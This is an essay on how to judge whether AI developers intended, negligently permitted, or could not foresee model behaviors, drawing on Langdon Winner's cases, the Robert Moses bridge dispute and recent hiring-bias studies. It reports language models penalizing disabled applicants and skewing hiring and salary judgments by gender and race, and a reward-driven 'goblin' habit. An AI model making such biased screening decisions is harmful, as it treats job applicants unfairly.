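# Judging developer intent from the behavior of AI models

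## Three verdicts on a model's behavior, and how that behavior is made

Judging developer intent means working out whether the organization behind an AI model wanted the model to behave as it does. The question usually comes up after something has gone wrong, such as when a chatbot gives slanted answers or a screening tool passes over qualified people. Some observers say the company wanted this, some say it never bothered to check, and some say nobody could have predicted it. People had similar arguments about bridges, factory machines and farm equipment long before there were language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and write more of it). "Developer" here means any organization that trains a model or runs one as a product, not an individual employee.

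Such readings can differ widely, as they do in the case of hiring. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 language models pairs of résumés for 177 American occupations and asked which candidate to hire. A short block on each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. When qualifications were equal, the fully trained models picked disabled candidates about 6% less often than candidates without a disability. They picked women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates.

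Suppose an employer uses one of these models, and three people investigate the disability gap. The first concludes that the developer intended it, because the gap was small in the raw models and grew by 152% in a later stage of training, where developers deliberately shape how a model answers. The second blames carelessness, because human employers give disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses, by the benchmark Wang and colleagues use, so anyone who builds a hiring tool should know to test for this. The third calls it an accident, because the same stage of training shifted the models toward women and Black applicants, and a developer who saw those results might have expected disabled applicants to gain too. The paper's figures don't rule out any of these verdicts.

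Their claims need sharper definitions. *Intended* means that someone with authority over the model aimed at the behavior, as an end or as a means. *Negligently permitted* means that nobody aimed at it, but the developer knew or should have known of it and failed to take reasonable care. *Emergent* means that nobody aimed at it and that a careful developer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Each of these is a claim about people and needs evidence. Failing to prove intent does not show that a behavior was emergent, and the case stays open until someone shows that even a careful developer would have missed the problem.

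### Molding machines, staircases and tomatoes

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner sorted older technologies along similar lines. He argued that the design of a machine or building can settle who holds power in a community, sometimes before anyone uses it. His best-known example, a set of low bridges on Long Island, is still disputed. The essay's other cases are more useful for making these distinctions.

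In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II put pneumatic molding machines into the foundry of his reaper factory in Chicago, at a cost of about $500,000. He was fighting the union of skilled iron molders at the time. According to MDWiki's *Cyrus Hall McCormick II*, strikers had forced him to reverse a 15 percent wage cut in 1885, and the molders had led the walkout. The machines needed only unskilled workers, but they made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. The company abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

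This is a clear case of *intended*, mostly because of one remark. According to the historian Robert Ozanne, from whom Winner took the story, McCormick saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men". The poor castings alone would prove little, since the machines were largely untested and a factory owner can make a bad bet. The remark explains the timing and the losses, which would otherwise be only suggestive.

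Nobody left such a remark about wheelchairs. During the 1970s, disabled Americans organized to point out how many buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing fixtures kept them from moving about freely. Winner thought it safe to say that these designs arose more from "long-standing neglect than from anyone's active intention". But a neglectful design counts as negligently permitted only if its architect should have known whom it would keep out, which gets easier to show with time. An architect could perhaps have pleaded in 1930 that nobody had raised the matter, but not in 1980, after a decade of campaigning. The verdict on a staircase can therefore depend on when someone designed it, just as the verdict on a flaw in a model can depend on when the company released it.

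Winner offered the tomato harvester as a case that neither "intended" nor "unintended" describes. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s. It cut the plants and shook the fruit loose, replacing crews who had picked by hand and saving five to seven dollars a ton. But each machine cost more than $50,000, which only a large farm could justify. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had gone by the late 1970s. Winner knew of no one who called this a plot, and William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the case, specifically said the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. In Winner's view, agricultural research had favored big business for so many decades that large growers had the advantage before anyone began designing a harvester.

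Zielinski (2024), in *Do Tomatoes (Still) Have Politics?*, argues that the politics of tomatoes are "more intentional than Winner argued", and ties mechanization to the racist politics of the Bracero Program, which brought Mexican laborers to American farms from the 1940s to the 1960s. Older evidence supports part of this. Vandermeer (1981), in *Agricultural Research and Social Conflict*, describes an openly planned "systems approach", with conferences where researchers identified the obstacles to mechanical harvesting. The share of California's tomatoes picked by machine rose from 1% to 95% in six years, whereas mechanizing cotton had taken thirty. According to de la Peña (2013), the goals were to make money, keep the crop in California and deal with the labor shortage that many expected once the Bracero Program ended.

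Both sides can be right. An action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, a point that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. "Replacing hand pickers" describes something the planners plainly aimed at, since a picking machine has no other use. "Driving out more than 3,000 growers" describes the same work, and none of these accounts produces a planner who aimed at that. So a charge of intent has to name the result it is about. (Nor does the growers' fate count as emergent. A machine at that price was always likely to squeeze farmers who grew a few tomatoes on the side, and a careful planner could probably have worked that out.)

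The harvester also had many makers, who wanted different things. Vandermeer mentions Bishopric Products, which gave two Purdue University researchers $83,910 to develop bulk storage for processed tomatoes. Bishopric already built tanks for breweries and wanted to sell more tanks. An AI developer is also made up of people who want different things, so "the company wanted it" can mean that one team wanted something narrower.

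### Who aimed, and who knew

People arguing about intent often conflate the question of whether anyone aimed for the behavior with the question of what the developer knew and did about it. The two questions can have different answers, as they did for an odd behavior in models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI trained this personality by scoring sample answers and rewarding those that suited it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the scoring turned out to favor answers with creature words. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers outside the setting, probably in part because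 model-written answers went back into the training data.

OpenAI says the habit of mentioning goblins began as an emergent behavior, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that, since no one stood to gain from it. OpenAI noticed the habit in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but did not find it especially alarming. It found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then and showed the habit again, so OpenAI added a written instruction to curb it in Codex, its coding tool. By that point OpenAI knew about the habit, though it had not planned it.

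Hardly anyone minds the goblins. If the model instead penalized disabled applicants, that behavior might still count as emergent in the first release, but it would be negligently permitted in a later release if no one had tried to fix it. Winner's distinction between deciding whether to adopt a technology at all and deciding on its particular features is useful here. However a feature came about, someone makes a yes-or-no decision to release the model, based on what the company knows at the time.

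Knowing about a result is also different from aiming at it. Moral philosophers have long studied this difference under the name of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle is that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The popular illustration, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* credits to Michael Bratman, compares a terror bomber with a strategic bomber. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The strategic bomber destroys an arms factory and expects the blast to kill the civilians next door. Both may kill the same number of people, but they would act differently if the civilians left town the night before. The terror bomber would have to go and look for them, while the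 strategic bomber would still bomb the factory and be glad they had left.

We can apply the same test to developers, at least as a thought experiment. Suppose a company tunes its chatbot to refuse questions about making poisons, and expects that it will also turn away some chemistry students. If an engineer found a way to spare the students, the company would presumably use it. The students' trouble is a foreseen side effect, which means the developer expected and accepted it but did not aim at it. Whether the developer also permitted it negligently depends on how bad the harm was and how easily the company could have reduced it. A developer that weighed the harm and did what it reasonably could fits none of the three verdicts, and it is better to say so than to force the case into one.

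A developer can also intend an instruction without intending its results. OpenAI deliberately instructed the model in its Nerdy prompt to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but the training led the model to talk about goblins.

Something similar may lie behind the hiring results. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests of six models on three tasks, in which every gender bias favored women (22 to 0) and every racial or ethnic bias favored the minority group (21 to 0). One hypothesis in the paper is that developers overcorrected, training their models to avoid unequal outcomes for marginalized groups and unintentionally making them favor those groups. The paper did not test this hypothesis, but notes that a clean test would compare models before and after the later training. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison on ten matched pairs of models and found that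 the advantage for women grew by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%. This is good evidence about where the bias comes from, but not about what developers intended, because a developer who wanted the bias would have produced the same figures. Telling the two apart would require seeing the instructions themselves, and where to look for those depends on how the developer shaped the model.

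### The layers that shape an answer

In a survey of possible sources of surprising model behavior, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that such behavior rarely has just one cause. Developers can shape behavior at several layers, from the text a model first learns from to the interface that displays its answers. Anyone who alleges intent has to say at which layer someone acted, because the layers differ in who works on them, how precisely they shape behavior, and what records they leave.

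| Layer | Who makes the choices | How specific the choices can be | Written trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Data teams | Coarse: which sources to include, what to leave out | Data recipes and filtering code, seldom public |
| Post-training | Training teams, hired writers and raters | Exact in the single example or reward, uncertain in how far the lesson spreads | Rating guidelines, example sets, reward code, mostly internal |
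| System prompt | The developer's product staff, or a business customer | Very fine, down to one word | The text itself and its edit history |
| Search and tools | Product engineers, plus whoever writes the pages that a search finds | Fine for the choice of sources, loose for their content | Settings and search logs |
| Filters | Safety, policy and legal staff | Very fine: single topics or phrases | Block lists, rules, logs |
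| Product design | Product managers and designers | Fine for what the product asks and shows, loose for the effects | Design documents, test results, the product itself |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection. The developer picks the sources and filters, but nobody reads most of the documents, and few people could predict how a given choice will affect a given answer. Faults can therefore arise unintentionally. CSET gives the example of a system that learns mostly from résumés with men's names and then does badly on résumés with women's. Developers can also shape the model deliberately, such as by leaving out a source because of the opinions in it, but the effect on any one answer is hard to control at this stage.

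Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), says it first trains the model on ideal responses from people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and reward signals from several sources push it toward the better ones. Developers have much more control here than in pretraining. A company can write an example that contains exactly what it wants, though it cannot be sure how broadly the model will generalize from it.

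Researchers disagree about how much bias each of these two stages contributes, and the answer seems to vary with the behavior. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined models that change an answer to follow a cue in the question. In four of five model families, the raw model did this on about 0.2% to 4% as many question pairs as its post-trained version, which suggests that the bias came mainly from post-training. The exception was the raw Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba. By contrast, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise in models' answers to prompts that mentioned different demographic groups, and found that the disparities between groups mostly existed before post-training, which generally raised the scores but left the groups in much the same order.

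The hiring result, the suspicious observer's best piece of evidence, is also weaker than it looked. The raw models barely responded to qualifications either, and post-training raised the weight that models put on each qualification by 235% to 352%, more than the growth in the disability gap. A model that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to discriminate while doing it, so part of the growth in the gap may come simply from the models starting to use the résumés at all.

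Olmo 3 was the only model family in the study with fully open training data, so outsiders can inspect what it was trained on. Its post-training set holds about 2.15 million examples, of which 110,295 concern safety. Wang and colleagues found that 4.6% of these safety examples mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, where disability was mentioned 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. The safety examples came from three existing collections, so the gap looks much more like the neglect behind Winner's staircases than the deliberate design of McCormick's foundry. This is still only a correlation in one family. A test would be to retrain the model with more examples that argue for disabled people's equal standing and see whether the penalty shrinks.

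A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. It is the easiest layer in which to prove that someone meant to give an instruction, because the instruction is plain text that other people may find. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that users found the line about goblins in OpenAI's public code. But the person who writes a prompt may not have the authority to speak for the developer. CSET blames "system prompt sabotage" for a period when Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up conspiracy claims about white genocide in South Africa. If CSET is right, someone chose the prompt's words on purpose, but the developer did not intend the behavior.

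Harmless text can also change a model's behavior. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, tested leading models as résumé screeners. The models showed little bias with a bare prompt, but they favored Black and female applicants when the prompt included realistic background on the employer, such as a description of Meta. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, reports the difference in interview rates as up to 12 percentage points. The effect remained after every phrase about diversity was deleted from the Meta text, and it also appeared with a description of the software company Palantir and a job in Texas. A recruiter who pastes in the company's "about us" page intends only to describe the company.

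This matters as much for judging how careful a developer was as for judging what it intended. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a large audit with a minimal prompt that told the model to act as a hiring manager, look at one job posting and one candidate, and answer yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen later models showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black names of up to 3.01 points. These figures are useful, but a developer that ran only this test would not know how its model behaves with a customer's real prompt.

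Search and other tools give a model outside material when it answers a question. CSET's example is a calculator, which makes a model far more reliable at arithmetic. With web search, responsibility for the answer is shared, because the developer chooses the search engine and perhaps a list of trusted sites, but other people write the pages. A slanted answer may come from a slanted choice of sources or just from what was on the web at the time.

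Filters block or rewrite text on its way in or out. Many users noticed that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, refused to criticize China's ruling party. CSET says that the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the model and ran it independently, which would mean that a filter around the model caused them, not its training. A rule against one political topic is hard to write by accident, so a filter like that is strong evidence that the people who wrote it intended the refusals, whether they cared about the topic or only wanted to stay out of trouble with the authorities.

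Product design settles what the product asks of the model and what users see. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 résumés and completed each in twelve versions, with the same work history but different signs of gender and ethnicity. They then asked five models, each in two recruiter roles, for a salary estimate, a list of jobs and a short recommendation. The male version got the higher average salary in all ten combinations, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The job lists showed only a small tilt toward management for men, while the recommendations used warmer words for women and fewer words for drive and competence. (Some of this comes from the set-up, because the male and female versions also carried different stock adjectives. Name, title and pronouns explained roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap in the cases where the researchers could detect their effect.)

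By contrast, most of the recent models favored women in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test. One firm could therefore sell salary estimates and another yes-or-no screening, both built on the same model, and their products could have opposite biases without anyone at either firm having thought about gender.

Designers of hiring tools may rely on two safeguards: a human who makes the final decision and a form that leaves out race and sex. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research that casts doubt on both. In an experiment with 528 participants, people who screened résumés alongside a moderately biased AI followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Other work found that hiring tools can produce unequal outcomes even without data on protected attributes. A developer that adds either safeguard gives some evidence that it did not intend to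 discriminate, but to show reasonable care it would also have to check that the safeguard works.

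## The low bridges of Long Island: a claim about intent and fifty years of checking it

The best-known charge that someone built prejudice into a design is that Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, made the bridges over his Long Island parkways too low for buses so that poor and Black people could not get to the beach. The story first appeared in print six years before Winner's essay made it famous. Since then people have written to engineers, gone through endnotes and measured bridges, and they still disagree. Nobody has had fifty years to check a charge against an AI developer, so the bridge dispute is a good case for learning what evidence of intent looks like and how people misread it.

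Moses (1888–1981) held no elected office, but at his peak he had more power than any mayor or governor, according to History News Network's *Fact Check*. In the 1920s he created Jones Beach State Park on Long Island, which opened in 1929, and parkways to bring drivers there from the city. A parkway is a landscaped road meant for pleasure driving. Most of the argument concerns the Southern State Parkway, which Moses planned in 1925, and the bridges that carry other roads over it.

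### One engineer's memory

The story comes from Robert Caro's critical biography *The Power Broker* (1974). *We Live in a Motorized Civilization* (Boeing, 2021) notes that the book did lasting damage to Moses's public image. Caro wrote that Moses wanted to restrict the use of state parks by "poor and lower-middle-class families". Moses had already vetoed a branch of the Long Island Rail Road to Jones Beach, and he then instructed one of his engineers, Sidney Shapiro, to build the bridges too low for buses. Buses had to use local roads, which made the trips "discouragingly long and arduous", according to the page of the book reproduced in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Caro also described "further measures" against Black visitors. Buses needed permits to enter the parks, and Black groups that chartered buses found the permits very hard to get.

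Two details of this passage tend to drop out of later versions. Caro presented the bridges as a measure against the poor and the permits as the extra measure against Black visitors. He also described buses as taking a slow route to the beach, not as unable to reach it. (If no bus could get there, Moses would have had no reason to withhold permits.)

Glenn Kessler, The Washington Post's fact checker, checked Caro's endnotes in 2021, and Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked* reprints much of what he found. The notes list only Shapiro as a source for the order to build the bridges low. The claims about race have more support. Both Shapiro and Paul Kern, a law secretary at City Hall under Mayor Fiorello La Guardia, told Caro that Moses thought Black people were "dirty". Kern and Paul Windels, La Guardia's chief lawyer, supplied the details about the permits and about the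 swimming pools that Moses kept cold because he believed this would deter Black swimmers.

By Caro's account, Shapiro, who became chief engineer and general manager of the Long Island State Park Commission, took the order himself. He gave Caro 100 hours of interviews on the condition that nothing appear while he was alive, and he died in 1972. He is more believable because he could gain little from the book and was admitting his own part in the scheme. But he was recalling an order from some forty years earlier, had no document to back him up, and was dead by the time readers had questions. James Joyner suggests in his Outside the Beltway post that Shapiro may have had an agenda regarding Moses, but doesn't say what it was.

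Caro's other witness was Lee Koppelman, a regional planner on Long Island. Koppelman was driving along a parkway when he noticed how low a bridge looked. He measured the next one roughly with his arm, then bought a yardstick and found that the one after that was eleven feet high at the curb. He didn't measure any more. "I knew right then what the old son of a gun had done," he told Caro. Koppelman could testify to the height of one bridge, but he only inferred from that height why Moses built it that way. His remark therefore adds an interpretation to Shapiro's testimony and does not corroborate it.

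Moses answered the book in a 23-page typed letter. Nettler (2013), in *What Did Robert Moses Think of 'The Power Broker'?*, quotes his complaint that it was "full of mistakes, unsupported charges" and personal attacks. This blanket denial is weak evidence, because Moses would have wanted to write it whether the charges were true or false.

### How the story changed

Winner gave the bridges three paragraphs in 1980 and credited the evidence to Caro. He described about two hundred low overpasses, some with "as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb", and buses twelve feet tall. He also merged Caro's two groups, so in his account the bridges reflected both class bias and racial prejudice. He had done no new research on Moses and did not claim to have. He later told the German sociologist Bernward Joerges, "I am not interested in theories, I am interested in moral issues."

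For that purpose, Winner wanted a clear case of one person building a social aim into a physical structure, and readers remembered the one he chose. In a post to a mailing list for historians of computing, James (2015) observes that teachers tend to treat the whole essay as "the Moses bridge paper". James thinks its other examples make a stronger argument, and suspects that students prefer the bridges because "racist bridges" sound contentious and taking a side on them lets students express who they are.

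Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, compares retellings of Winner's story to the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. One of his former assistants had retold it in a leading German sociology journal. In this version, Moses was an architect, dead for decades, who had designed the bridges in the thirties, his highways were the only way to the beaches, and Winner had grown suspicious of the bridges and looked into them himself. None of these details are in Winner's essay, and Moses was still alive when it came out.

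Caro's own later telling also differs. *Why weren't they grateful?* (Wei, 2015) reproduces a passage in which Caro writes that Moses opened his Long Island parks during the 1930s, that many poor people could reach them only by bus, and that the bridges "embodied racism in concrete". This version shifts the emphasis from class to race and leaves out the local roads. Caro may have been compressing a long book into a few lines, so the difference doesn't show that he was wrong in 1974 or later. But someone who read only the short version would try to check a different claim from the one that Shapiro's testimony supports.

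### Joerges's objections

Joerges's article was the first prominent challenge to the story, and many people still cite it as the refutation. Its most serious objection is that Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses out, because American parks commissioners banned trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles from parkways in general. Timothy Davis, who studied scenic roads, explained in a letter to Joerges that the custom went back to the park drives of the 19th century. The people who ran those drives kept out heavy wagons, which damaged the surface and spoiled the calm, and only rarely let in horse-drawn sightseeing buses. NYC Urbanism quotes Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who ended up believing Shapiro, as saying that this ban "had nothing to do with racial discrimination".

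Shapiro died long before Joerges raised this objection, but he had an answer to it. In a later interview, Caro recalled Shapiro telling him that Moses's people did get a law passed against buses on the parkways, but that "legislation can always be changed" and "it's very hard to tear down a bridge once it's up." On this account, the low bridges were meant to keep buses out even if a later government dropped the ban.

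One of Joerges's own examples shows that the worry was realistic, and that a parks commissioner who wanted to keep buses out for good could not rely on a regulation. He found a single exception to the national rule, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, George Washington's home. The bus companies won it after long and heated debates, arguing that the road followed an old horse-drawn trolley route and that many visitors depended on public transport.

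Still, Shapiro's remark explains only why Moses would want a bridge as well as a law, not why he wanted the buses gone. A commissioner who cared only about quiet roads and scenery would have feared the same lobby and might have taken the same precaution. In the interview, Caro does report Shapiro as saying that Moses wanted to keep poor people, particularly poor people of color, away from Jones Beach. But this is Caro's paraphrase, and the words he quotes directly are about laws and bridges. "People of color" also sounds more like Caro's later vocabulary than that of an engineer who died in 1972.

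Caro's notes might show what Shapiro said about the reason. The New York Historical Society holds Caro's archives and exhibited some of them in 2024 for the book's fiftieth anniversary. According to 99% Invisible's *Roman, Elliott, and Robert Caro*, the exhibition included notes from his interviews with Moses and with Lillian Edelstein, who lost her home to one of Moses's expressways. Notes on the bridge conversation would be better evidence than anyone's recollection of it, though they would still record a forty-year-old memory.

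Engineers also wrote to Joerges about cost, the other explanation they gave him. Long Island already had good transport, they said, so the considerable expense of higher bridges was hard to justify. The Columbia University historian Kenneth Jackson gave Kessler a similar account, according to Outside the Beltway. "Caro is wrong," he wrote, because Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridge designs, had said that the height was due to cost. Jackson's evidence is of the same kind as Caro's, since each relies on the word of a man who had worked on Moses's projects, Vollmer for Jackson and Shapiro for Caro. If anything, Vollmer's version was the more comfortable one for a designer to give. The construction accounts would be better evidence than either man's word.

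Joerges also argued that people could reach the beaches in other ways. A railway had run from Manhattan to Long Island since 1877, and there was a dense network of ordinary roads. He also mentions the Long Island Expressway, but it can't have helped anyone in the 1920s, because 99% Invisible's *The Power Broker #10* describes Moses as still planning it after the Second World War. Joerges adds that other things kept poor families away. In a 1951 report to the mayor, Moses complained that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to the already overcrowded Coney Island.

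All this is a good reply to the assistant's version, in which the parkways were the only way to the beach, but a weaker reply to Caro, who had written that the buses took local roads. It also concerns what the bridges achieved, not what Moses wanted from them. He could have hoped to keep people away and failed. Similarly, an almost entirely white beach would prove little about the bridges, because high fares or hostile staff could have had the same effect.

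Joerges also suggested that the bridges were low because Moses took great care to fit each one to its surroundings. This may well be true, and it would explain why their heights vary. It doesn't obviously explain why they would be lower than bridges on other parkways whose designers also cared about scenery.

Joerges's own sources were thin. He had letters from engineers and from Davis, a 1996 interview with Jackson, and books by historians, several of whom took a kinder view of Moses than Caro did. Jackson told him that generations of students had looked into episodes of *The Power Broker* and found many doubtful or tendentious, but the article does not say which. Joerges admits that he did not survey who visits Jones Beach today and relied on "possibly impressionistic findings" from people who wrote to him. He reports no bridge measurements of his own. He also states that Moses "never pursued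 explicitly racist schemes" without discussing the permits, for which Caro had two named sources.

The article's summary makes a stronger claim than its argument does. The summary calls the story "counterfactual", while the body says only that Moses "may not have built the small bridges with discriminatory intent". The article's evidence can support this much weaker claim.

### Whether anyone can settle it

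Two British sociologists, Woolgar and Cooper, responded in the same issue of the journal with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999). They argued that Joerges was wrong to write as if anyone could establish Moses's true intentions. They called the bridge story a kind of urban legend, an "essentially inconcludeable narrative" that people will keep retelling and reinterpreting no matter what researchers find.

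They also printed a bus timetable. According to a post on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, they had talked with the journal's editor about publishing it alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". A timetable can show that buses ran to the beach, which would refute the claim that they couldn't. But Caro had written from the start that those buses used the local roads.

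According to James, some scholars objected to the response because they thought a researcher should either answer the question or keep quiet, while others found it a useful reminder that historians seldom get a "smoking gun".

Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replied that urban legends have no known author and almost never rest on traceable documents. The bridge story, however, has an author, and a reader can follow it from Winner to Caro to Shapiro. Joerges also pointed out that people with practical decisions to make sometimes need a fairly definite version of events.

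This seems right, and it applies well beyond bridges. Woolgar and Cooper had good reason to doubt that anyone would ever be certain about Moses's intent. But the evidence on a question can get better or worse even if the question stays open. In 1999, nobody in this exchange had compared the Long Island bridges with similar ones elsewhere, although anyone could have done so with a car and a tape measure.

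In the same reply, though, Joerges backed away from the historical question. Moses's intentions, he wrote, "do not play any significant role in my own argument". He had wanted to make two other points: that teachers should be careful with parables, and that things have much less power over people than Winner thought. He had chosen "revisionist historical sources" on Moses to suit that argument. The historical part had been short and inconclusive in his first draft, and he expanded it because a reviewer found it "a bit without proof". He even disowned the article's harshest line, that Caro and Winner "don't know what they are talking about", as the opinion of Moses and the engineers. (In the article the line is in his own voice, as a summary of what the engineers had told him.)

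None of this makes his objections wrong, since the ban on buses was real whatever his reasons for bringing it up. But he says he wasn't trying to find out what Moses intended, which weakens the article when people cite it as proof that Moses had no such intention.

### Measuring the bridges

Campanella, of Cornell University, had long doubted what he called "the Jim Crow bridge story", although he had little doubt that Moses was a bigot. In 2017 he decided to check. According to Kessler's summary, quoted in Outside the Beltway, he recorded the clearances of 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on other parkways of the period and compared them with those of the 20 original ones on the Southern State. NYC Urbanism reports that the Southern State bridges had an average eastbound clearance of 107.6 inches (2.73 meters) and that four of them were under eight feet. The highest average in the comparison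 was 123.2 inches (3.13 meters), on the Saw Mill River Parkway north of the city. Campanella concluded, "It appears that Sid Shapiro was right."

Campanella's comparison was the best new evidence in decades, largely because he chose a good baseline for judging whether Moses's bridges were unusually low. He used parkways that also banned commercial traffic, dated from roughly the same era, and had served as models for Moses's own. Ordinary highway bridges would have been a poor choice, since engineers design them for trucks. The result could easily have gone against Shapiro, because if the heights had matched, the simplest explanation would have been that Moses copied what everyone else was building. The heights differed, so Joerges's statement that Moses "did nothing different" from other parks commissioners is wrong about the height of his bridges, though it may be right about the rules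 on his roads.

Whether the difference shows a plan to stop buses depends on how tall the buses were, as Peter Shulman pointed out. Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University who had told Kessler that the story was largely debunked, put a modern bus at about 118 inches. Winner had given twelve feet, or 144 inches. The table compares buses of both heights, and a hypothetical smaller one, with the average bridge on the two parkways.

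| Height of bus | Average Saw Mill River bridge (123.2 in) | Average Southern State bridge, eastbound (107.6 in) |
|---|---|---|
| 144 in (Winner's figure) | 20.8 in too low | 36.4 in too low |
| 118 in (Shulman's figure for today) | 5.2 in to spare | 10.4 in too low |
| 105 in (invented, for comparison) | 18.2 in to spare | 2.6 in to spare |

If Winner's figure is right, a bus could not have passed under the average bridge on any of these parkways. Moses would then have gained nothing by making his bridges lower still, and the extra inches would need some other explanation. The story is most plausible if buses in the 1920s were between about nine and ten feet tall, because they would have fitted under the typical bridge elsewhere but not under his. Shulman said he didn't know how tall they were, and Kessler's article, including Campanella's remarks, doesn't give a height. Manufacturers'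 catalogs from the period would probably settle the question, so it is odd that it remains open after such a long argument.

Average clearance is also the wrong measure, because a bus has to fit under the lowest bridge on its route. Four bridges under eight feet would have stopped even the invented bus in the table. But drivers need a margin for bumps, so Shulman is probably right that a nominal clearance of 123.2 inches would not have been safe for a 118-inch bus. To compare the parkways properly, we would want the lowest clearance on each.

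The clearance under an arched bridge also depends on where it is measured, because the arch is lower at the curb than over the middle of the road. Koppelman's eleven feet and Winner's nine feet are both figures for the curb, so a bus in the center of the road might have had more space. Road crews may also have laid new asphalt since the 1920s, which would reduce the clearance a little each time. Neither problem would spoil Campanella's comparison if he measured every bridge in the same way and the roads had similar histories, but both are reasons not to treat his figures as the exact heights that Moses ordered.

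Cost also remains a possible explanation. The Saw Mill River Parkway follows a river valley, where a crossing road may already be well above the parkway. Southern Long Island is mostly flat, so builders there would have had to raise the crossing road on ramps or dig the parkway down, and each additional foot would have cost money. A builder trying to save money might have built lower bridges without thinking about buses. Comparing only bridges on flat ground could test this. If Moses's were still a foot lower, cost would seem a much weaker explanation.

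### What Moses probably wanted

The charge contains three claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The narrowest is that Moses built the bridges low to keep buses off his parkways. Shapiro's testimony, the ban and Campanella's measurements all support this claim. It is probably true, though the missing bus heights and the question of cost leave some doubt.

A larger claim is that Moses wanted buses off the parkways to keep poor people out of his parks. His veto of a train line to Jones Beach matters more here than the bridges, because neither parkway tradition nor the price of a bridge can explain it. Joerges suggests another motive for the veto: Moses blamed the railroad and ordinary roads for the commercial development that was spoiling Long Island. But in a 1945 speech to lawyers in Nassau County, which 99% Invisible quotes from Caro's book, Moses told them to figure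 out "what sort of people you want to attract into Nassau County", including their income levels. He said this twenty years after he planned the Southern State, and he was talking about residents, not beach visitors. Still, it is a fairly direct statement that he thought public planning should sort people by income.

In the same period, planners asked Moses to leave fifty extra feet along the Long Island Expressway for a future rail line. He refused, even though the city and state would have paid. Caro saw this as part of the same pattern. Robert Fitch, whom Joerges cites, instead held the Regional Plan Association responsible. Fitch thought this private planning group with corporate backers had designed most of what people credit to Moses. If he is right about the expressway, it is weaker evidence about Moses himself.

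Most retellings claim that Moses lowered the bridges to keep out Black people, which is the least supported of the three claims. He was almost certainly prejudiced, and the testimony about the permits suggests that he acted on it. But he could have had other reasons for building low bridges, and Caro's 1974 passage linked them to class. NYC Urbanism combines the measurements, Shapiro's account and the railroad veto, and concludes that Moses likely lowered the bridges to exclude both lower-income and minority New Yorkers. This is a fair reading for income, but for race it relies mostly on what we know of his character.

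He surely foresaw that the two groups overlapped. In the terms used above for developers, excluding Black visitors could have been a foreseen side effect of the bridges even if it was the whole purpose of the permits.

### Twenty bridges become twenty parkways

The dispute reached national politics in 2021, although Joerges had expected people to cite the story less and less. In November, US transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg was explaining how a new infrastructure law would help neighborhoods that highways had damaged. As Brasuell (2021) recounts in *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, he mentioned an underpass too low for a bus carrying "mostly Black and Puerto Rican kids" to a beach, and said this obviously reflected racism in the design. Republican politicians ridiculed him, many writers defended him, and Kessler's fact check followed.

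Another fact-checker, PolitiFact, had examined similar remarks by Buttigieg that April and repeated the story as something Caro "reveals". In a post quoted by History News Network, the New-York Historical Society said the low bridges had forced people without cars to make long journeys over local roads, "effectively barring them" from the parks. The post mentioned the local roads, which other versions had left out, but turned Caro's discouragement into something close to a ban.

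Even Campanella's check has been misreported. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reported that he had compared the clearances of "20 New York parkways", but he had compared 20 bridges on one parkway with 20 on a few others. Brasuell gives the comparison correctly. Newsday's version makes the baseline look several times broader than it was, so a reader would think that Moses's road stood out from almost every parkway in the area, when Campanella had shown only that it stood out from a few.

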